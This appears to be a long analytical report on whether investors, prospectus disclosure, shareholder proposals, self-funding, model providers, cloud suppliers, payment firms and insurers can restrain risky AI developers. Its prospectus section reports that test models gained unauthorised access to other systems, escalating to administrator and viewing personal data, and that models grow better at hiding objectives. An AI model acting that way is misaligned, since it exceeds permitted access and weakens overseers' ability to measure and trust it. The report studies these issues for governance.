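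Levine repeated his warning in early November and added that the offering would weaken shareholders' rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). But stronger rights wouldn't necessarily make the company safer, because investors who mainly want a higher share price could use them to replace directors who delay a model, just as investors like Levine could use them to replace directors who take too many risks.

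Many large investors don't choose between AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, from June, predicted that most institutions would "effectively index" the big AI companies, owning some of each. Such a fund doesn't favor the safer company. Axios also said some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. There was no sign of this in the final price, although an ordinary company with the same business might have sold for even more.

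### SpaceX sold its shares too

SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, went public in June 2026, about five months after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. It raised about $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including extra shares the banks had an option to buy. The company was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and about $1.95 trillion by November, according to ABC News.

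A month after the listing, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with a failing grade. Within six months, stock market investors had given record sums both to a developer that built its reputation on safety and to SpaceX, which owns xAI. A poor safety record evidently doesn't prevent a company from raising money. It may still lower the share price, but SpaceX's share price doesn't show whether it does, because investors were also buying its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

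### Will the share price punish a delay?

Once an AI company is listed on the stock market, investors revalue it every trading day. A visible accident would probably lower the share price, which gives the company a reason to be cautious, but an expensive delay would probably lower it too. The law professor Roberto Tallarita expects investors to press Anthropic if safety decisions hurt its profits, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

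Pressure may also come from inside the company. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If delaying a model reduced the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper. Staff may be willing to accept this, and many joined because they care about safety. But if they objected to a delay, they could put strong pressure on the board, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

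On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. The founders' votes protect him from impatient shareholders, so he is better able to keep this promise than most chief executives, though he hasn't yet had to keep it while the share price was falling.

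### What a prospectus has to disclose

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must publish a prospectus that describes the main risks of buying them. A fact is legally material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under this test, harm to patients, for example, matters only because it might also harm the investment.

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's disclosure to investors and 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Some of what Anthropic disclosed is quite specific. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more login details, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information.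 Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The company also admits that its models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. Its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still plays down the danger. He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and presents self-improving AI as the core of the business, without which Anthropic would lose to its rivals.

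Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives companies a good reason to be frank, because investors can sue if a prospectus contains an important falsehood or is misleading because of something it leaves out. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so the underwriting banks have a legal reason to ask questions as well as a reputational one.

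A company may also get into legal trouble by warning that something could happen when it already has. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed Facebook's shareholders to sue over a warning that someone could misuse its users' data, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. An AI developer whose models have broken into other companies' systems would risk a similar suit if it said only that they might.

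But the law punishes the company for misleading investors, and it doesn't require the product to be safe. Suppose the developer of the hospital-hacking model goes public at $83 a share and hides its test results. The truth comes out after an attack, and the shares fall to $60. Investors who bought at the listing could claim up to $23 a share. If the developer had disclosed the results and released the model anyway, those investors would probably have no claim, because they knew what they were buying. The patients can't sue under this law in either case.

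A long list of dangers in a prospectus protects the company, since investors can't easily accuse it of hiding a danger it listed. The SEC doesn't judge the dangers. Anthropic states on the front of its prospectus, as every company must, that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor checked that the document is accurate or adequate.

Disclosure may do more good through readers other than investors. Journalists, lawmakers and regulators learned details about the four models that Anthropic might not otherwise have published, and some of these readers can act on behalf of people who own no shares.

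### Can shareholders vote for more safety?

Some shareholders have used nonbinding proposals to press technology companies about AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on how it used AI and whether it followed any ethical guidelines. The proposal received 37.5% of the vote, which is high for a proposal that management opposes. At Amazon that year, a proposal for a board committee on AI risks received about 10%.

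In 2025, shareholders at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta voted on further AI proposals, on subjects such as training data and the use of AI to target advertising. All of them failed. Most were requests for a report, and none were requests to hold back a dangerous model.

Founders' extra votes can hide how much support a proposal has. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control slightly more than half of its votes. Suppose they have 51% and oppose a proposal that 60% of the other votes support. The proposal gets only about 29% of the total and appears to have failed badly, although most outside investors wanted it. At Anthropic, a proposal that the founders oppose would lose even if every other shareholder supported it. The company warns investors that they may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For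 AI IPOs*.

American regulators have also made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025 the SEC's staff gave companies more room to argue that a proposal concerned ordinary business or had too little to do with the company. In November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing most of these arguments for the coming season and let companies rely largely on their own judgement. These changes may help explain why far fewer environmental and social proposals reached a vote in 2026. They may also explain why average support for proposals rose, if companies left out the less popular ones.

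Under the federal rule, an investor can submit a proposal after holding at least $2,000 of shares for three years or $25,000 for one year. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing therefore can't submit one before November 2027, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then. State law can restrict proposals further. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies based there to accept proposals only from investors who own at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes. SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

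## How far can a small team go without outside money, and what does it escape?

Due diligence, board seats and shareholder votes work only on companies with outside shareholders, so a firm that can fund itself avoids all of them. Cheaper technology can also weaken investors' influence over companies that still take their money, as it did in software twenty years ago.

### When starting a software company became cheap

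Before 2006, the founders of an internet company usually had to buy servers and networking equipment before they knew whether anyone wanted their product. That year Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts, so founders could pay for more as demand grew.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied how investors reacted to the arrival of cloud computing. They used data on the first venture capital rounds of 8,961 start-ups between 2002 and 2010. They compared eight kinds of business that gained a lot from cloud computing, including software and online retail, with businesses that gained little, such as drug and semiconductor companies.

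First rounds in the affected industries shrank by 15% to 27% relative to other industries, or by about $670,000 to $1.3 million. Funds also spread their money across more companies and took board seats less often, an approach people in the business call "spray and pray". The number of companies in these industries that raised a first round rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, compared with a rise from 350 to 450 elsewhere. The chance that an investor took a board seat fell by 14% to 21%.

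A simple model explains why funds behaved this way. Suppose a start-up needs X for its first round and Y for its second. If the first stage goes well, the company has a probability q of eventually being worth V. The fund should invest only if the chance that the first stage goes well is at least:

X / (qV − Y)

In an example from Ewens and colleagues, a fund first invests $4 million in a startup. If the startup has early success, the fund invests another $10 million for a 40% chance of a $100 million payoff. To break even, the fund needs the chance of early success to be at least 13.3%. If the first investment falls to $2 million, a 6.7% chance is enough, so the fund will now back riskier startups that it used to refuse. But its partners have no more time than before, so each company gets less of their attention.

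The other results fit this model. Founders in the affected industries became younger and less likely to have started a company before. Their companies failed more often, but those that raised a second round had gained more in value. So investors reduced supervision just as they began backing less experienced founders. The board data are incomplete because the researchers couldn't always tell when an investor had joined. Still, the main results held up in checks for other causes, such as the financial crisis and the arrival of the iPhone.

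Cloud computing delayed founders' need for money, but those who wanted to grow still had to go back to investors. Among companies that lasted at least three years, those in industries affected by cloud computing had raised as much in total as those in other industries. The file-storage company Dropbox rented Amazon's machines until 2015 and then moved to its own to save money.

Investors often had less control over start-ups that began raising venture capital later. Ewens and Malenko (2025) traced the boards of 7,780 start-ups in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*. Among start-ups that first raised venture capital in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round, compared with about 25% among those that first raised it in 2013. They estimate that cloud computing reduced the chance of investor control after the first round by about 7 percentage points, or a quarter,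 in the industries it affected.

Low costs are only part of the explanation, because founders also gained bargaining power when more funds competed to invest. Investors still tended to win control as a company kept raising money, and they controlled 62% of boards after the fourth round. A company that can stop raising money after one or two rounds may never give investors control.

### Training a frontier model still takes billions

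AI has made many kinds of company cheaper to start, but not frontier developers. The computing power needed to train a leading language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. Computing power per dollar is also rising, but more slowly, so training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $500 million on a training run this year would spend $1.75 billion next year and about $6.1 billion the year after.

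Building data centres costs even more. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A developer can rent computing power instead, but the data centre's owner needs the rent to cover those costs.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek was the main exception. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. In 2020 High-Flyer started running a supercomputer that had cost over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) and had more than a thousand advanced chips. In 2023 it created DeepSeek. Liang ruled out fundraising, a stock market listing and commercialisation for the new company, according to the commentary *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*. High-Flyer paid for everything, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's models won worldwide attention.

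DeepSeek's founder owns a hedge fund that manages about $10 billion, a resource few founders have, but even that wasn't enough for long. By April 2026, training the company's V4 model reportedly cost more than $500 million per run, and five senior researchers had left for the technology companies Xiaomi and ByteDance, according to Noqta. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

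Liang gave up very little power in return. He put in 20 billion yuan of the total himself, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The other 30 billion or so would have bought at most about 9% of the company. Catenaa reports that most of the other investors don't own DeepSeek shares directly but joined a partnership that Liang runs. They agreed not to sell for five years and got no votes. Only China's state AI fund received direct shares and a vote.

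Investors who can't vote or sell their stakes can do little except refuse to fund the next round, and DeepSeek's investors didn't refuse. In July, DeepSeek told prospective backers that it was pausing its second round, according to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). By the end of October it had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, 27% of it state money, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. A week earlier, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) had reported that DeepSeek wanted the money for training, computing power and hiring.

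A rich parent company can keep a frontier developer free of outside investors for a few years. It also gives the founder time to become famous enough to raise money on almost any terms they choose.

### Using a frontier model gets cheaper every year

A small team that rents a model pays none of these costs directly, and the price of renting is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, falls 13-fold a year. Work that costs $1 million today would then cost:

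- after one year, $1,000,000 / 13 ≈ $77,000
- after two years, $1,000,000 / 13² ≈ $5,900

The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, which *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) describes in full. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

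When a model first reaches a new score, the cost falls about 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate has slowed to about 4.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a lower overall rate of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would turn $1 million into $10,000 to $40,000 after two years. Many people could still pay that from their savings.

None of this makes training cheaper. Developers spend more on each new frontier model, while the price of doing what last year's model could do falls sharply. That falling price matters for safety because a dangerous ability remains dangerous after a better model comes out. Suppose that when a developer releases a model, using it to break into a hospital network costs $1 million. Only rich groups could afford that at first. If the price followed Roodman and Bye's average, a team of three could afford it two years later.

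The cost of real attacks may fall more slowly than the cost of answering test questions, because an attacker also pays for failed attempts and for checking the model's work, which benchmarks don't measure. Legitimate businesses also tend to use more AI as the price falls. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models offer 90% of the leading models' capability at a sixth of the cost, but that total use has risen sharply. If a firm used 25 times as much AI while the price fell to a thirteenth, its bill would almost double.

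Some of the fall may also be temporary. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies have been making large losses, so their investors may be subsidising customers. If so, a self-funded firm that rents a model depends partly on other companies' venture capital, and its costs could rise when those investors want a profit.

### How long before anyone can download the same ability?

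A firm that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to accept the terms a provider sets for renting one. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

That may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two groups on 17 benchmarks. On tests with public questions, open-weight models were four to six months behind. On private tests, which developers can't train for, they were eight to ten months behind. The private tests are probably a better guide to how the models handle new problems, though the comparison rests on only about 110 results.

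On these figures, if a developer keeps its hospital-hacking model behind strict safeguards, others may be able to download something about as capable within four to ten months. The delay could be longer or shorter, because the averages measure general ability, not hacking. The developer of an open-weight model might also remove its most dangerous skills before publishing it. But if the developer doesn't, anyone who can rent a large enough machine can run the model with no provider watching.

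### Companies with large revenues and few staff

The share of new start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to 36% in the first half of 2025, according to the *Solo Founders Report 2025* from Carta, a company that keeps start-ups' ownership records. The rise began before chatbots could do much useful work, so AI can't be the whole reason for it.

High revenue per employee also doesn't show by itself that a company is independent of investors. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earned about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Yet few companies have raised more from investors, because frontier developers spend most of their money on computing power. A company with few staff can do without investors only if its other costs are low too.

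Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator, described itself in 2022 as a self-funded team with 11 full-time staff. By 2024 it was making about $300 million a year, according to a lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed against it in June 2025. The studios accused Midjourney of copying their characters and ignoring requests to add safeguards that other image generators already had. Midjourney replied that copyright law allowed it to train on their work.

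The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Midjourney and three other image generators before the 2024 American election. Midjourney produced misleading pictures about the election in 65% of tests, compared with about 33% for the others, all owned by companies with outside shareholders. Midjourney is only one self-funded firm, and it may have done worse for reasons unrelated to ownership. It also had no investor to tell it to restrict election pictures, but in the same month it stopped users from making pictures of the two main candidates.

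Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, has an even smaller team. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, expected $1.8 billion in sales in 2026 with two full-time employees, himself and his brother, according to Drug Discovery and Development. In 2024 Sam Altman predicted that AI would soon make possible a one-person company worth $1 billion, and in April 2026 *The New York Times* presented Medvi as nearly such a company.

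That works out at $900 million per employee, but the figure is misleading because Medvi is a middleman, according to Moneywise. Other companies employ the people who make and supply the drugs, and presumably take much of the revenue. Medvi mostly finds customers.

The company seems to have used AI to deceive some of them. The Decoder's *Telehealth startup Medvi generated billions in revenue with AI-powered fake advertising* describes profiles of doctors who didn't exist, fabricated videos and artificial before-and-after pictures, which reporters at the news site Futurism had investigated. Moneywise reports that Medvi had also received a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and faced a class action. Before generative AI, a company would have needed writers, designers and actors to make this much fake advertising, and any of them might have refused or talked to a journalist.

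Outside shareholders might not have stopped this. The FDA warned 30 online sellers of weight-loss drugs on a single day in March 2026, mostly over unlawful marketing, and had sent another large batch of letters before that, according to Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance*. In September 2025 the FDA also warned Hims & Hers, a much larger rival that had raised venture capital and then listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Misleading advertising was evidently common in the industry, regardless of who owned the companies.

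### What a self-funded firm doesn't have to do

A venture fund's contract usually entitles it to see a company's accounts and budgets. A self-funded firm has to share these only with the tax authorities and perhaps a bank. In the United States, it generally doesn't need an audit either, unless a lender or someone else it deals with asks for one. Losing these checks doesn't matter much for a danger like the hospital-hacking model, since investors rarely seem to ask for safety tests and auditors check accounts. But a founder who regularly meets outsiders who can ask awkward questions has some reason to prepare answers.

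Without investors, a firm may also have no outside directors. Ewens and Malenko found that the average venture-backed start-up had 4.5 directors, of whom about two were investors, 1.7 were executives and 0.8 were independent. Delaware allows a corporation to have a single director, who can also be its founder, chief executive and only shareholder.

The public loses less from the lack of independent directors than one might think from the numbers. In Ewens and Malenko's account, independent directors join a start-up's board mainly to settle disputes between founders and investors. For instance, a company was 19% more likely to have an independent director after its first funding round if its investors had often replaced chief executives elsewhere. These directors protect founders and investors from each other, so a company without investors has much less need for them. They aren't appointed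 to protect a hospital's patients, though one who heard about a danger to those patients could still object.

A small firm also has less to lose in court, so Shavell's model predicts that it will take less care than a large company with billions in the bank. Outside investors wouldn't change that by much, because limited liability protects them too.

### Who is left to speak up?

Losing employees may matter more than losing investors, because employees are more likely to know what is going on. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, the SEC 7% and shareholders 3%.

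A private company without investors or an audit would lack the shareholders and auditors who together exposed 13% of the frauds. A company without staff would lack the employees, who exposed 17%. Having no staff probably removes more scrutiny than that 17%, because journalists and regulators often depend on insiders, as they did in the Theranos case.

The number of employees matters as well. Suppose everyone at a company knows about a serious danger, and each person has a 5% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. With 50 employees, the chance that at least one of them speaks up is:

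1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

With three employees it is about 14%. In practice colleagues influence each other, and most people in a large company wouldn't know the truth. But the three people in the small firm are likely to be its founders, who chose each other and would lose the most if it came out. At Medvi, the founder's brother was the only other full-time employee.

Speaking up also often harms an employee's career. In 82% of the cases where Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name the employee, that person said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given different duties as a result. Employees expose more fraud when they can be paid for it. In health care, where people who reported fraud against the government could claim part of what it recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

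These figures cover fraud at large companies, most of which had shareholders, journalists and analysts watching them. Nobody has comparable data for companies with two or three people. A danger to the public may also be easier or harder to recognise than a fraud. An engineer who watches a model break into a test network knows at once what it can do, while fake accounts can take months to understand.

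Besides reporting a danger, employees can refuse to work on a product, which may delay it if the company can't replace them quickly. OpenAI's staff had this kind of power in 2023, though they used it to bring Altman back. A founder who has AI agents do most of the work doesn't face that risk from people.

Small firms aren't completely hidden, because many rely on outsiders. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, passed $1 billion in annual revenue in 2024 without outside investors. But it depended on many contractors, some of whom sued over how it classified and paid them. Contractors and suppliers may notice something wrong, but each usually sees only part of the business. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may not even need contractors or suppliers.

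### Are founders more careful when nobody is pressing them to grow?

A team without investors also has nobody demanding faster growth. That pressure may help explain why fraud suits are more common at newly listed companies with venture capital. Ewens and Malenko add that a fund may want a company to go public too early because it needs to sell its shares and raise money for its next fund.

A self-funded three-person firm that spends $40,000 a month and has $1 million saved can survive for 25 months without selling anything. The developer of the hospital-hacking model has twelve months of cash and investors who expect it to raise more at a higher price. If both discovered a serious danger a few weeks before launch, the small firm could delay for longer.

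But founders can pursue growth without pressure from investors. Medvi had no venture fund on its board pushing it toward $1.8 billion in sales. A founder who owns the whole company keeps all the profit from a risky launch, and a rival's launch puts as much pressure on a self-funded firm as on any other. Founders may refuse outside money because they want to be careful, or because they don't want anyone to question them.

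DeepSeek had more freedom from investors than almost any other frontier developer, and used it to concentrate on research and to publish its models' parameters for anyone to download. The Decoder reports that even when Liang first took outside money, he told investors that research came before short-term profit and that DeepSeek would keep building open models. An investor who wanted to protect the value of those models might have objected to giving them away. The motive would have been financial, but keeping the models on DeepSeek's own servers would also have let the company withdraw them later.

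## Can suppliers and insurers do the checking instead?

A firm without investors still needs other companies to provide a model, computers to run it on, a way to collect customers' money and sometimes insurance. Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve a dangerous firm. They also deal with the firm all the time, whereas an investor may look closely only before a funding round.

### What model providers check

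A firm that rents a model sends every request to the provider's computers. The provider can scan the requests for signs of misuse, refuse some and close the account. It may also learn things that no investor would hear. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed details of their operational security.

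Customers must accept a usage policy, which typically forbids things like breaking into other people's computers. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company may close an account for repeatedly violating its policy, for signing up from a country it doesn't serve, or for breaking its other terms.

Providers check customers more carefully before giving them the models that are best at hacking or biology. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at exploiting security flaws to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI had launched a broader programme in February, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals who want its less restricted models must pass a government ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires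 hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to the standard level of access.

Providers can also restrict particular requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, it blocked the model from answering some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic still offers the newest version of its most capable model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to vetted organisations.

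A provider that built the hospital-hacking model could meet all four conditions for a working check on its customers. It has tested the model, so it knows the danger. It can refuse access, and it can do so before anyone attacks a hospital. It also has some reason to care, because a customer that pays $5,000 a month isn't worth a scandal, though that reason is weaker when the customer pays $500 million a year. But these rules restrain only the customers, so the provider still decides for itself whether to release the model.

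Renting also lets a provider withdraw access later. In 2026 the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 or transfer them to foreign nationals. Anthropic then shut off access, although it wasn't clear that the law covered remote use of the models, as the think tank IAPS explains in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

### How many accounts do providers close?

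Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It had reported closing 690,000 in a six-month period a year earlier and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025.

This sixteenfold rise in a year may partly come from counting more kinds of violation, so it doesn't show that dangerous misuse rose as much. The 2025 page described bans for violating the usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentions breaches of other terms and use from unsupported countries. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Those were only the cases with enough detail to analyse, but they suggest that serious attackers make up a tiny share of all banned accounts.

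Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the most serious cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including scams, surveillance, biological misuse and weapons development. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic closed the accounts in every case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. This is a mildly encouraging sign for restricted access, though a provider can count only the misuse it finds.

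Closing an account often comes too late for the victims. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. They also stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use a model and charge it to the owner's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An ID check wouldn't have stopped them, because the account belonged to a legitimate business.

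Attackers can also spread their work over several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began reporting, and October 2025. It also describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that a group may use different models at different stages. Each provider then sees only part of the plan, and that part may look harmless.

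Providers can partly solve this by sharing information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a scam operation in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. But companies that share warnings also compete for customers. A security researcher, or someone pretending to be one, can apply to OpenAI after Anthropic turns them away.

### Who hears the appeal?

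In the first half of 2026, 398,000 people appealed after Anthropic closed their accounts, and about one in nine of them (42,000) got the decision overturned. The same rate across all bans would mean about 1.2 million accounts closed by mistake, but the true number is probably much lower because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Still, a small firm that depends on Claude could have to stop work overnight if its account were closed by mistake.

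Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the systems that detect violations and also reviews appeals. A licensing authority would usually have to give reasons and defend them in court, while a private company can mostly choose its customers.

Customers may not know about a restriction. After a backlash over Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. A larger problem, according to Axios, is that two companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools. A hospital's own defenders might need the restricted model to find the flaws that attackers would use. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it planned to expand its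 verification programme to reach more of them.

### Cloud companies and very large training runs

A developer that trains its own model has no model provider, but it usually rents computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies supplying this power protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of it, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

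Cloud companies could do much of this checking without reading a customer's code or data. They know from their billing records how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Measurements of electricity use and network traffic can help show whether the customer is training a model or just running one. In one set of experiments, software identified ten types of AI model from such measurements with 95% accuracy.

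Even that may not be good enough. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a year and has to report ten of them. If its software misclassifies 5% of the reportable jobs and 5% of the rest, it will flag nine or ten reportable jobs along with about 500 others. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and investigating the unclear cases.

A customer might also split one training run among several cloud companies so that each part falls below the reporting limit. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult at the frontier, because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If regulators set the limit just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to hide the next one, and few companies can supply that much.

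Under this scheme, a regulator would know that someone was training a huge model, but not whether the model could break into a hospital network. Checking that a developer had run a particular safety test would generally require access to its code and data. Secure hardware might let a developer prove that it ran the test without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated the method for commercial use.

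The proposal also leaves out small firms to protect privacy and keep costs down. Heim and colleagues discuss a limit of 10²⁶ operations, which they estimate would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days. A three-person firm that rented eight of those chips for the same period would use about 1/7,500 of that computation. It could run a capable open-weight model, and perhaps train away its safeguards, without coming near the limit.

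### What became of the idea in American rules?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs and owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

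The Institute for Security and Technology objected in published comments that attackers could invent an American identity or pay an American to open the account. The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no further step. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order still showed such reporting to be practical, though nobody had tested how accurate it would be if a company tried to cheat.

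American rules have since concentrated on China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets companies export some chips there only if the buyer screens out unauthorised remote users. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), went further with a new rule that it said would stop companies getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries.

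The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100 chips, far fewer than the 60,000 in the earlier scheme. But because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, it doesn't cover a firm in Ohio that rents 5,000 chips, even if the firm's model is dangerous.

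The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power over cloud services. It passed the House of Representatives in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill's sponsors are also concerned mainly with Chinese companies.

### When card companies and app stores refuse

Payment firms know little about AI, but few businesses can survive without them. In December 2020, *The New York Times* reported that the pornography site Pornhub hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. Days later, Pornhub removed all videos uploaded by unverified users, which made up most of its collection.

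The card companies therefore had enough power to force the change and could act in well under three weeks. Victims had complained for years before a newspaper widely publicized the problem, so the companies had lacked either knowledge of it or a strong enough reason to care.

App stores have similar power. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed that Apple had threatened to remove Facebook from its store in 2019, after the BBC found people using Facebook's apps to trade domestic workers. After the threat, Facebook took down many of the accounts and posts, although its staff had already known about the problem. During the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. The apps stayed available, though either company may have pressed xAI privately.

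The same power can hurt people who have done nothing illegal. In July 2025, an Australian campaign group pressed payment firms over games that depicted rape and incest. The game store Steam removed many titles, and the smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including those unrelated to the complaint, while it reviewed them. Mastercard said it hadn't evaluated any game or required the restrictions. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that the firms handling its payments had cited Mastercard's rule about damage to its brand. The games' makers lost sales and couldn't tell whose decision to challenge.

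A payment firm would probably notice if an AI company cheated its customers, because the customers would dispute the charges on their cards. But patients at a hospital that uses the company's AI never paid the company, so they have no charge to dispute. To the payment firm, a subscription to a dangerous AI agent looks like any other software subscription until someone complains publicly.

### How could an insurer reward care?

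An insurer promises to pay certain losses, so it has a reason to find out how likely they are. Suppose the hospital-hacking developer wants $500 million of cover, and the insurer thinks there is a 4% chance each year that it will have to pay the whole amount. Its expected claims are $20 million a year, before expenses and profit. If better safeguards would cut the chance to 2%, the insurer could charge $10 million a year less. The developer should pay for the safeguards if they cost less than that, even if its managers don't care about patients.

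An insurer can also set conditions, such as requiring that outside experts test each new model before release and that the insurer sees the results. It can exclude a particular danger from coverage, which leaves the developer to pay for any harm it causes. An exclusion may discourage a customer that requires proof of insurance before signing a contract.

Insurers' conditions have worked elsewhere. After ransomware claims jumped around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies whose staff could log in remotely with only a password, and the companies added a second check. But when the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for directors' liability insurance in the 2000s, they found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered. An insurer may not try to improve a company's governance if it can charge enough to cover the risk.

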